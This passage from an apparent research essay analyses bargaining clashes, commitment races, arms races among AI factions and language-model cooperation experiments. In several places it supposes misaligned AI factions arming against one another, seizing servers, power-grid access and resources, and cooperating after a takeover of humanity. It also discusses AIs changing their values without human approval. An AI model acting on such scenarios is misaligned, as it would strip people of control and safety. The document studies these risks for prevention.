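The next table shows how the clash depends on A's limit if A always insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

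| Most that A can use | A's demand | B's demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6.67 | 11.67 |
| 6 | 5 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.56 | 10.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

When both can use all 10 units, the two rules give the same answer. Systems with different rules can therefore deal peacefully for years while their positions are similar, then clash once their positions differ. Even then, they clash only if each side holds the rule that favours it. If A and B swapped rules, A would ask for 3.75 and B for 5, leaving 1.25 units unclaimed. Systems that choose a rule before they know whom they will meet can't tell which of these outcomes to expect, but a system that already knows its position has a reason to commit to the rule that favours it.

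### Whether clever systems would avoid the fight

A would be better off accepting 3.75 units than getting nothing. But if A always gave in, others would have reason to demand more from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes giving in only some of the time. If he were splitting $10 with another player who demanded $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the other player would earn slightly less on average than the $5 he considers fair.

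In the example, A would accept B's demand for 6.25 slightly less than 80% of the time. B would then get just under 5 on average, so it could do as well by asking for 5. This should deter B if it demands 6.25 only to get more. But if B sincerely believes that 6.25 is fair, it may keep asking, and both would get nothing about one time in five.

Other researchers replied that B may reason as A does and refuse to adapt to A's idea of fairness because it thinks adapting would weaken its bargaining position. Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem since 2009, is less sure than Yudkowsky that it has a good solution even in theory. Kokotajlo has said that he expects truly rational systems to handle commitment races better than people would, but that he isn't confident the first advanced systems will be rational in this sense.

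*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more confident that superintelligent systems can avoid these races when they bargain at a distance by simulating one another. It argues that such a system loses its chance to commit freely only when it reads the other's commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes if it doesn't look. Both sides then choose their demands without seeing the other's, and because each knows this, both have a reason to ask for about half.

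The essay also proposes a rule to limit the damage from small mistakes. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. But the damage grows quickly with the size of the overlap. If both committed to 60%, each would end up with 20%, and if both committed to two-thirds, nothing would be left. In the clash over computing power, the rule would leave A with 2.5 units and B with 3.75.

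Within days the writer had withdrawn much of the claim, and by 13 April 2025 gave the solution only a 75% chance of working, because a system might imagine its rival accurately by accident. Three days later the writer described a potentially fatal flaw. A system could gain by making an exception for any rival that bound itself to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. Giving in to such a rival avoids a fight, and it can't have encouraged the demand. But if systems make this exception, a rival that commits blindly to an extreme demand gets its way after all, and the race may start again. The writer still thought the rule might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

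### Why independent development makes clashes likelier

Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that AI systems are much more likely to have incompatible bargaining rules if developers build them independently. A system that fails to reach agreements in training usually earns less reward, so it learns to bargain well with the kinds of partners it meets there. But it may do badly with a partner that learned different habits elsewhere.

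Torges finds a similar pattern in people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers from Western university students were usually between 42% and 48% of the sum, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find that people cooperate less in games with people from other cultures than with people from their own. Torges considers this weak evidence, because the players may simply distrust strangers.

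In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two copies of GPT-3.5 had a similar problem. They failed to clear the road for emergency vehicles because they had learned different conventions. But neither had any reason to prefer its own side of the road, and a single message might have solved the problem. Clashing bargaining rules are harder to reconcile because each system does better if its own rule prevails.

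Developers who copy each other's methods may still build systems with incompatible bargaining rules. Torges notes that even the same training procedure can produce them, because training starts from random numbers. Systems could also end up with different assumptions about whether rivals are bluffing. If one system believes its threat is credible and the other takes it for a bluff, they may fight even though they agree about what is fair.

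#### Why intelligence may not help

Torges thinks that later, smarter systems would not necessarily solve the problem. He imagines the Cuban Missile Crisis with a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev. The real leaders both wanted to avoid nuclear war and still came close to one, and he thinks greater intelligence alone would not have guaranteed a peaceful end.

Earlier training or an early commitment may fix a system's bargaining rule before the system is clever enough to question it. Even systems that are free to change their rules have to agree on which one to adopt. In the example, the Nash solution gives A 1.25 units more than the other rule does and B 1.25 units less, so choosing a rule is another dispute over the same 1.25 units. If the systems look for a fair way to choose between the rules, they face that dispute again.

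Torges accepts that reasonable systems might settle the matter by discussing which principles a fair rule should satisfy. His only objection is that training may not reliably produce systems that reason this way.

#### Compatible systems or one joint system

He thinks developers could solve the problem more easily than their systems could, because the developers know less. A developer that can't predict whether the Nash solution will help or hurt its system has little reason to argue for or against it, but it can easily see the value of avoiding a war.

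Developers could make their systems compatible, for example by agreeing on how to reward them in training or on common guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. Such an agreement is largely self-enforcing, since a developer that breaks it risks hurting its own system as well as its rival's. Alternatively, developers could build a single joint system, so that no separate systems would need to bargain.

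Torges tends to think that a joint system would be better for the world, partly because developers would find it harder to back out. But he suspects that the cost of running a joint project would push developers towards compatible systems, and he knows of no case in which rivals merged just to solve this kind of problem.

The two options affect the risk of a joint takeover differently. A joint system would put all the power in one goal-bloc. Compatible bargaining rules would leave the blocs' goals as different as before, but would also help misaligned blocs agree on how to divide whatever they took from people.

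### Remedies that leave goals and rules different

In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, published Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. It describes ways to make bargaining failures less destructive even if the two sides never agree on what is fair.

AI systems that can read one another's commitments could make their own commitments conditional on what they read. In the prisoner's dilemma over servers, A could commit to keeping to its share if and only if B has made the same commitment. If B does so, both get 3 instead of 1, and neither can cheat.

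This works less well when the two sides have to divide something. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may bind their successors before finding out. An AI could commit to backing down if the demands clash, but a rival that knows this can demand more and wait for it to give way. Each side may therefore prefer to commit without conditions. Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period, during which each side can withdraw its commitment after seeing what the others have done, but this can start new races.

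#### Making failure cheaper

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The usual idea is to keep the original demands but replace the fight that follows a deadlock with something less destructive.

One version is a simulated war. In the earlier example, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If both honour the result of the simulation instead of fighting, they avoid that loss. The deadlock is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and neither has to lower its demand.

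DiGiovanni also describes a form of renegotiation, using an example in which two AIs are deciding which values to give a successor. A demands that half of the values be its own. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but if these clash and both sides have signed up to renegotiate, each proposes that they fight for control without doomsday devices. The result may still be terrible, but it is better for both than B setting off the device.

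*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* reports a stronger result for systems that are sufficiently transparent to one another. They can use strategies that guarantee each side at least what it would get from its least preferred deal. In the clash over computing power, A would get at least the 3.75 units that B's rule leaves it, and B would get at least the 5 that A's rule leaves it. B could not raise its guarantee by demanding more, because A's demand sets that guarantee.

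The next table compares the ways of handling the clash.

| What happens when A demands 5 and B demands 6.25 | A gets | B gets | Units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fight to the end | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Each destroys part of the other's share, under the 2025 rule | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| A gives in 80% of the time (averages) | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Each gets what it would have had by conceding | 3.75 | 5 | 1.25 |

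In the last arrangement, the two sides lose only the disputed units. Each does at least as well as in any other row, and neither has to accept the other's idea of fairness.

#### Surrogate goals

A system can also redirect threats towards something harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named these harmless targets "surrogate goals" in 2017.

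Suppose A runs hospitals and B might threaten to shut them down. A builds a successor that still cares about the hospitals but would mind the deletion of a certain worthless file very slightly more than a shutdown. B can now put just as much pressure on the successor by threatening the file, which is slightly easier for B. If the successor refuses and B carries out the threat, the hospitals stay open. The successor has to give in to threats against the file exactly as often as A would have to threats against the hospitals, because otherwise B would have a reason to go back to threatening the hospitals.

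#### Why a system might refuse

An arrangement that helps everyone can still fail if one party expects to do better by staying out. DiGiovanni describes several reasons a system might refuse. A system that has less to fear from a deadlock may demand more. Rivals that stay out may bargain harder against a system that takes part. The two sides may also insist on different arrangements, which brings back the original problem.

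A system could address the first worry by showing that its demands don't depend on the arrangement, but researchers disagree about how to define this independence. Suppose a system demands 60% whether or not its rival takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse. It passes a test that compares its demands with and without the rival's participation, but fails a stricter test that compares its demands with those it would have made if it had never expected the arrangement.

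The guarantee in the last row of the table also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the two systems commit independently, so neither can gain by announcing its commitment first. It also assumes that each can check what the other's commitment would have done in circumstances that never arose, and that neither expects a rival to bargain harder as a result of refusing to take part. Present AI systems can't verify one another's commitments in this way, and the systems in a real race would not commit independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without independent commitment, but he wants to check this more carefully. In some settings it is also hard to tell whether a safe improvement exists. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives efficient methods for some cases and proves that others are NP-hard, which means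 that no known method for them stays fast as the problem grows.

#### How early decisions could rule the remedies out

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, but he worries that early AI systems or their developers might accidentally make this impossible. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. Letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't reach any humans would avoid this at little risk.

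The agenda includes tests of whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements. DiGiovanni and his colleagues have found that the models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported first results from these tests in its *Summer Update 2026* but said very limited staff capacity was holding the work back.

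Timing may matter most for surrogate goals. A system that adopts one before deciding what to demand has something to lose if a rival carries out a threat against the surrogate, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If the system has already fixed its demands, it may have set them high because it expected to deflect the threats. Its rivals then have less reason to accept the arrangement.

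## Arms buildups among AI factions

How much a faction can demand in a bargain depends on how well it would do in a fight. Even factions that settle every dispute peacefully therefore have a reason to arm, and arming can use up most of their resources.

Arms can include more than weapons. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, treat spending on lobbying and lawsuits much like spending on guns. For AI factions, arms could include computing power used to search for flaws in a rival's software, copies of an AI that guard servers or break into them, hidden access to power grids and cloud accounts, or physical weapons. Persuasion would also count if the factions compete to win over the people who control the data centres.

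### Guns or butter

Economists study this kind of waste with a model in which each party divides its resources between "guns" and "butter". Butter is whatever a party wants to produce, and guns determine who gets it. Jack Hirshleifer published an early version in 1988, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) set out a two-party version in *Economics of Conflict*.

Suppose *n* equal factions each own *R* units of computing power. Faction *i* spends *g*<sub>i</sub> on arms and puts the rest to useful work. Any faction can seize what the others produce, and each ends up with a share of the total equal to its share of all arms. If *G* is everyone's spending on arms, faction *i* gets

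(*g*<sub>i</sub> ÷ *G*) × (*nR* − *G*) = *nR* × *g*<sub>i</sub> ÷ *G* − *g*<sub>i</sub>

An extra unit of arms costs the faction 1 and brings in *nR* × (*G* − *g*<sub>i</sub>) ÷ *G*², so it keeps arming until the two are equal. Because the factions are alike, each spends the same amount *g*, and *G* is *ng*. The condition becomes *R*(*n* − 1) ÷ (*ng*) = 1, which gives

*g* = *R*(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

With two factions, each puts half of its resources into arms. With three, each puts in two thirds, and with ten, 90%. None gains an edge, since all are equally armed and get equal shares. But a faction that cuts its arms alone ends up with less. If two factions have 100 units each and one cuts its arms from 50 to 25 while the other stays at 50, the first ends up with about 42 units instead of 50.

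Factions whose goals partly overlap would arm less. Suppose each faction gives the others' gains a weight *r*, a measure borrowed from evolutionary biology, where 0 means it doesn't care about them and 1 means it values them as much as its own. A unit seized from another faction is then worth only 1 − *r*, because the faction also minds the other's loss, while a unit of arms still costs a full unit of useful work. The result is

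*g* = *R*(1 − *r*)(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

This extension is an illustration and not part of the published model. It implies that an *r* of 0.5 halves the amount of arms, however many factions there are.

| Share of resources spent on arms | *r* = −0.1 | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 factions | 55% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 3 factions | 73% | 67% | 33% | 7% |
| 10 factions | 99% | 90% | 45% | 9% |

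A negative *r* describes factions that want their rivals to do badly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two competing economies in much this way. Each values its own AI capability minus some fraction of its rival's, so AI capability plays the role of arms. A side that slows down to make its AI safer falls behind, so both cut their safety efforts to the lowest level they can manage.

### How decisive arms are

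The result also depends on how much a lead in arms helps. Garfinkel and Skaperdas raise each side's arms to a power *m*, so a higher *m* gives the better-armed side a larger share. Two equal parties, each with resources *R*, then spend *mR* ÷ (*m* + 1) each on arms, which is a third of their resources when *m* is 0.5 and half when it is 1. *Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (2026), which models war among any number of parties, also finds that total arms rise with *m* and with the number of parties.

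Hirshleifer (1995) concludes in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that armed coexistence lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and every party keeps enough income to survive. In the example with ten factions, each has 10 of its 100 units left after arming. If each faction needs 15 units to keep its systems running, they can't all survive, and some will collapse or submit to others.

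Adding factions doesn't always lead to more arms. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989), success can depend on the difference between two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. A side with 110 units of arms then has the same advantage over a side with 100 as a side with 20 has over a side with 10. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* finds that as this kind of contest becomes more decisive, at least two contestants bid as much as the prize is worth to the contestant who values it second most, while the others eventually drop out. An arms race among ten AI factions could therefore shrink to two, with the other eight giving up the prize.

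Human groups often arm less than these models predict, because each member gives up its whole contribution but shares the prize with everyone. Suppose two groups fight over a prize of 100. If each group acts as one, it spends 25. If each has 100 members who decide separately and split any winnings equally, it spends only 0.25. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken 2006) finds that when the model includes this free-riding, fighting and production can coexist even when arms are very decisive.

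Copies of an AI that share a goal would have no incentive to leave arming their faction to others, although copies each pursuing their own interests would. Close similarity within each faction could therefore make arms races between factions worse.

### Attack and defence

One faction may have better weapons or a position that is easier to defend. Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent this by giving one side's arms more weight. Suppose A and B have 100 units each, and each unit of A's arms counts four times as much as a unit of B's. In equilibrium, A spends about 33 units on arms and B about 67. A then gets about 67 of the remaining 100 units and B gets the rest. Together they spend half of their resources on arms, the same share as if their arms counted equally.

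An advantage that helps every defender does reduce the waste. As another illustration, suppose a unit of arms counts *d* times as much when it protects its owner's output as when it seizes someone else's. If A spends *a* on arms and B spends *b*, A keeps *da* ÷ (*da* + *b*) of its own output and takes *a* ÷ (*a* + *db*) of B's. Each side then spends

*g* = 2*R* ÷ (3 + *d*)

| Strength of arms in defence compared with attack | Share of resources spent on arms |
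|---|---|
| One third | 60% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Three times | 33% |
| Nine times | 17% |

It is unclear which of these rows would describe AI factions. Two recent models of AI in cyberattacks suggest different kinds of race. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) finds that, under certain conditions, a race between an attacker and a defender settles at the same point wherever it starts, and in one version that point favours the defender. But both sides keep spending resources on the race. Stronger defences at first lead the attacker to invest more, because there is more to wear down, and only later to invest less.

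*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a race in the financial system that can stay contained or run away, depending on which side of a boundary it starts on. In such a race, a small early lead could matter a great deal. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show which kind of race AI factions would face.

### Peace under the shadow of arms

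If factions settle instead of fighting, their arms spending depends on how they divide things in peacetime. Garfinkel and Skaperdas compare several arrangements for two equal parties. The table applies their formulas to factions with 100 units each, where war would destroy half of what they produce.

| Arrangement | Each spends on arms | Each ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| They fight | 50 | 25 |
| They settle and divide output in proportion to arms | 50 | 50 |
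| They settle, and each gets what it could expect from war plus half of what peace saves | 33 | 67 |
| Neither arms, and they split everything | 0 | 100 |

In the third arrangement, arms affect only the half of the output that would survive a war, so the more destructive war would be, the less the factions gain from arming. This is a problem for attempts to make conflict less destructive, such as the simulated wars that DiGiovanni discusses. If a simulated war destroys nothing but arms still decide who wins it, the third arrangement becomes the same as the second, and each faction puts 50 into arms and ends up with 50 instead of 67. Factions that agree to fight by simulation would also need to limit their arms.

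Real countries spend far less on arms than the basic model predicts. World military spending was about 2.3% of world income in 2023, according to Skaperdas and Vaidya, while two unrestrained factions would spend 50%. They explain such gaps with two quantities. One is σ, the share of income that laws or agreements keep secure, and the other is β, the degree to which arms decide who gets the rest. If two parties with a combined income of *Y* settle peacefully, each spends

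β(1 − σ)*Y* ÷ 4

If none of the combined income of 200 is secure and arms alone decide how it is divided, each side spends 50 on arms, as before. If half of the income is secure and arms decide only half of the division of the rest, each side spends 12.5. Skaperdas and Vaidya add that security takes a long time to build and is probably easier to destroy. New AI factions might begin with few rules that protect one another's property, so they could spend much more on arms than today's states do.

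Peace can also fail when both sides have too few arms, because one of them could then do better by secretly arming a little more and attacking. If war would destroy only 10% of the contested income, a settlement holds only if β is at least 0.4. In the example where nothing is secure, each side must then spend at least 20 on arms.

The cost of arms can be a reason for war, because a side that eliminates its rival no longer has to arm against it. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-period example, equal parties who value both periods equally prefer to fight if war destroys less than 20% of the prize. The more they value the future, the more destruction they will accept for a chance to eliminate the rival. AI systems that plan far ahead could therefore be less willing to accept an armed peace.

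### Inspection

Two factions could agree to limit their arms, but each would then gain by cheating. The next table uses the basic model again, with 100 units per faction, and shows what happens if one side secretly chooses the level of arms that is best for itself.

| Agreed arms | Each gets if both comply | The cheater gets | The other side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 61 | 49 |
| 20 | 80 | 94 | 43 |
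| 10 | 90 | 121 | 35 |
| 0 | 100 | almost 200 | almost nothing |

A small arms cut needs almost no enforcement, because a faction would gain so little by cheating. A deep cut would save much more but needs inspections good enough to catch even a small hidden arsenal.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses why such inspection is hard, citing the political scientists Coe and Vaynman. They argue that most arms control fails because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected side. The paper concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

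If an AI faction gave its rival a complete list of its servers, it would help to show that it was keeping to an arms limit, but it would also tell the rival what to attack. Counting the servers would not reveal their purpose, since the same data centre could analyse medical scans or search for weaknesses in a rival's software. The factions might avoid giving away targets if they could send copies of themselves to inspect each other and report only whether a limit had been broken, as Clifton and colleagues suggest for bargaining.

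### A leader and its rivals

So far, the factions have armed at the same time. If one develops faster, it may be able to disable a rival before the rival is ready to defend itself. Suppose the leader needs *A* months to prepare an attack, the rival needs *D* months to prepare a defence that would stop it, and the rival starts *L* months later. The attack comes in time if

*A* < *L* + *D*

Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare, a defence takes five, and the rival starts half a month behind the leader. The rival is safe, because its defence is ready after 5.5 months. If AI makes both kinds of preparation ten times faster but the rival still starts half a month behind, the attack is ready after 0.6 months and the defence after 1.0, so the leader can strike before the rival is ready. Faster preparation can therefore turn a harmless lead into a decisive one, even if it speeds up attack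 and defence equally. As with sudden shifts in power, such a lag is more dangerous for factions from different developers than for factions that run on the same model.

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* includes the counterargument that better information about relative position can reduce racing, because competitors keep trying only if they are uncertain who will win. But the same information could make a race more dangerous if a leader learns from it that an attack would succeed.

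If the leader can't strike in time, greater resources may give it little advantage. Suppose one faction has 120 units and the other 80. In the guns-or-butter model with *m* at 1, both spend 50 on arms, and each gets half of the 100 units that remain. Hirshleifer called this the "paradox of power". The poorer faction spends a larger share of its resources on arms because it has more to gain from seizing output than from producing it. The result holds only if the poorer faction has more than a third of the richer one's resources, and it may not hold if the two sides' work is more valuable when combined.

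Being better at useful work can be a handicap. If two factions have equal resources but one produces four times as much per unit of resources, the more productive faction gives up more output whenever it arms. It therefore builds half as many arms as the other and ends up with a third of their combined output. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite work showing that a party may reject a better technology, even a free one, to avoid this disadvantage. A faction that serves people well could lose ground in the same way to one that is good only at fighting, unless something protects what it produces.

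### Arms races among language models

Some experimental evidence suggests that language models arm when they don't have to. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five models in simulations of eight nations, each with one model playing all eight. Among other actions, a nation could raise or lower its military capacity by one point. Lowering it also improved the nation's standing abroad and its political stability.

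In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, military capacity rose steadily with every model and in every scenario. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that this happened even when the simulation began from neutral conditions. After reading the models' explanations, Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models tended to equate military spending with security. In some cases, a model used nuclear weapons to try to end a conflict.

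A single model controlled all eight nations in each simulation, so running on the same model was not enough to prevent an arms race between agents with different roles. But the models are now several generations old, and because they were playing nations, their choices may reflect what people have written about how nations behave. Rivera and colleagues also did not compare these groups with groups of different models, so it is unclear whether a mixture would have armed more or less.

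## Cooperation in single-model and mixed-model groups of language models

Arms races and wars among AI factions start more easily when AI systems can't hold back from grabbing what they could share. Researchers have tested this kind of restraint by having language models play small games for points. Nobody outside the group loses in these games, whereas agents in the pricing experiments cooperated at their customers' expense. The cooperation tested in the games is therefore the kind that people would want from AI agents that share a road or a pool of servers.

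In these games, as in the pricing experiments, even copies of one model usually play for separate rewards. The games therefore provide little evidence about agents that share a goal, but they can show whether running on the same model helps agents with conflicting interests cooperate.

A mixed group can do badly just because it includes a less cooperative model, so the fair benchmark is the average of the single-model groups, as in the pricing experiments. If model A cooperates in 90% of rounds with a copy of itself and model B in 10%, mixing them does harm only if the pair cooperates in clearly less than 50% of rounds, and helps only if the rate is clearly higher. In a group of five As and one B, the benchmark is the weighted average, (5 × 90 + 10) ÷ 6, or about 77%.

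### One uncooperative model in a pair

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four openly available models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the earlier example of two systems sharing servers. One was small (Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters) and three were larger (Llama with 70 billion, and Qwen with 32 and 72 billion). The models gave their moves without reasoning first.

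The researchers measured how far each pair was from a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect every time. If one model cooperates in a share *a* of the rounds and the other in a share *b*, the distance is

*d* = √(2*a*² + 2*b*²)

So *d* is 0 if neither ever cooperates, about 1.41 if one always cooperates and the other never does, and 2 if both always cooperate.

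| Pair | Average *d* of the two single-model pairs | *d* of the mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B and Llama 70B | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Llama 8B and Qwen 32B | 1.02 | 0.09 |
| Llama 8B and Qwen 72B | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Any two of the three larger models | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Two copies of any larger model cooperated in every round, while two copies of the small one almost never cooperated. If a larger model and the small one had behaved the same way when paired with each other, *d* would have been about 1.41. Instead, the small model defected and its larger partner soon did the same. *d* was at most 0.09, which means that neither model cooperated in more than about 6% of rounds on average.

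Mixing models harmed cooperation here, but cooperation broke down only when a model that defects met one that retaliates. Differences between models weren't enough to cause this, since the larger models came from two developers and cooperated with one another as reliably as with their own copies.

The same four models also played a game in which both players want to choose the same event, but one prefers the opera and the other football. This is a mild form of a dispute over which bargaining rule to adopt. In 11 of the 12 pairings of different models (counting each order of players separately), the models mostly or always met at the opera, the first player's favourite. Pairs of copies also tended to choose it. The opera was listed first, so the models may have shared a habit of picking the first option. Either way, different models had enough in common that they usually coordinated, though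 the second player got the event it liked less.

### How much models differ

A much larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), compared 25 models from seven developers in 51,906 trials of 38 games. Ten of the games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and games in which players pay into a common pot, measured cooperation. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

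These two figures are not quite comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other advanced models played only against simple programs, such as one that copies its opponent's last move. The other 16 models, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. But the range is also wide within each group, from 23% to 71.5% among the nine and from 1.5% to 57% among the 16.

The next table shows how five of the models responded to their opponents' moves in the previous round, and what they did in the last round of ten-round games.

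| Model | Cooperates overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

These habits explain how one defector can bring down a pair. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 plays an opponent that cooperates in 1.5% of rounds. After the first round, it would cooperate about

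0.015 × 92.8% + 0.985 × 4.5% ≈ 6%

of the time. A model that seems highly cooperative on average would then look almost the same as its opponent.

The last round resembles the situation of allies after a successful takeover, because nobody can punish a player that cheats. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, far above the 10–20% typical of people in such games. An ally that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro would be reliable until the takeover succeeded, when its partners would most need it to cooperate. A model's average rate of cooperation doesn't show whether it cooperates in the last round.

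#### Developers and generations

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, based on a comparison of averages and ranges without a formal statistical test. Anthropic's models averaged 55% cooperation, Google's 32% and OpenAI's 28%. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 54% and Google's from 8% to 57%, so the developer is a poor predictor of how a model from either company will play. Only Anthropic's four larger models were close together, at 69% to 71.5%.

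Cooperation also changed between generations, falling from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini and rising from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Successive versions of one product can therefore differ as much as products from rival developers. An AI system that had learned to trust one version would have little reason to trust the next.

#### Playing others and playing copies

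Most of the 16 models that played each other cooperated with other models about as much as with their own copies, or less. Every model counts equally in the averages for mixed and single-model pairs, so if none had cooperated more with other models, mixed pairs would have cooperated no more on average than single-model pairs. The results suggest that mixing slightly reduced cooperation overall, although Affonso does not give the size of the gap.

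The models differed much less in how they bargained. In one game, two players each demand a share of 100 points, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. In games between different models, average demands were mostly between 32 and 51 points, whether or not a model was cooperative in other games. Most of these pairs would have reached a deal. But the players are in equal positions, so the game doesn't test the clashes over fairness that can arise when positions differ.

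### Groups that have to reach a target

Mixing models can matter even if no model reacts to the others. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. The target is 120 units, or 20 each if split equally. If the pool reaches the target, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with a known probability.

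The researchers tested one model from each of five companies: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. Six copies of Gemini or Grok reached the target in every game, but six copies of Qwen reached it in only 2% of games. The Qwen copies usually contributed 2 units each in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at about 108.

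Five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen reached the target in 11 of 30 games, or 37%. The weighted average for the single-model groups is about 84%, so mixing lowered the success rate considerably. If five players contribute 20 units each and one contributes 18, they raise 118, 2 short of the target. The average contribution barely changed, but the group had no surplus to cover the shortfall. Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, which contributed nearly 21 each, could cover it.

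The same arithmetic explains why a mixed group can do better. Five copies of Qwen raise about 90 units alone, and a single copy of Grok, which often contributes 35 or more, can cover the remaining 30. Groups of five Qwens and one Grok reached the target in most of their games, far above the weighted average of about 18%, though Grok kept much less than the Qwens did.

Some models took advantage of generous partners. When GPT-5.6 Luna played with five copies of Grok, it contributed only 10.5 units instead of its usual 20. The groups usually succeeded anyway because the Grok copies contributed so much.

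These results count against both simple views of mixing. All six members of a single-model group make the same mistake, and a different model can correct it or introduce a new one. The outcome depends on the combination of habits in the group and on how much slack the group has. However, Huynh and colleagues ran only ten games in each condition, and one cheap model from each company can't represent all of that company's models.

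### When users copy whatever earns most

Cooperative models that do well may still lose users to models that earn more. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents compare earnings and tend to switch to the model used by an agent that earns more.

Within any one group, the player that pays least earns most, even if its low payment makes the group miss the target. Suppose the chance of disaster is 90%, and one Qwen pays 18 units while five Geminis pay 20 each. The pool misses the target, so each player has a 10% chance of keeping its savings. On average, Qwen keeps 2.2 units and each Gemini keeps 2. Six Geminis would have kept 20 each, so every player does much worse in the mixed group, but Qwen still does better than its partners.

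Qwen spreads when the whole population is a single group of six. At a 90% risk of disaster, the groups that result from copying reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models are chosen at random. When the population has 30 agents who keep forming new groups, agents can also see Gemini agents that did well in other groups, and Gemini spreads most at moderate and high risk. This shift already appears in populations of seven or eight agents. However, a different model can spread most if copying depends only weakly on earnings or if the researchers remove one of the five models.

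Larger groups had the opposite effect in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 512 users who each chose an AI model and told it to look after either the group or its own interests. Three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, wrote strategies in words and turned them into computer programs, which played the game for 20 rounds. Users often copied the model and instructions of someone who had earned more. The next table shows the population's final state, with welfare scored from 0% (the worst outcome the game allows) to 100% (the best).

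| Game | Told to help the group: groups of 4 | Told to help the group: groups of 64 | Welfare: groups of 4 | Welfare: groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common pot | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

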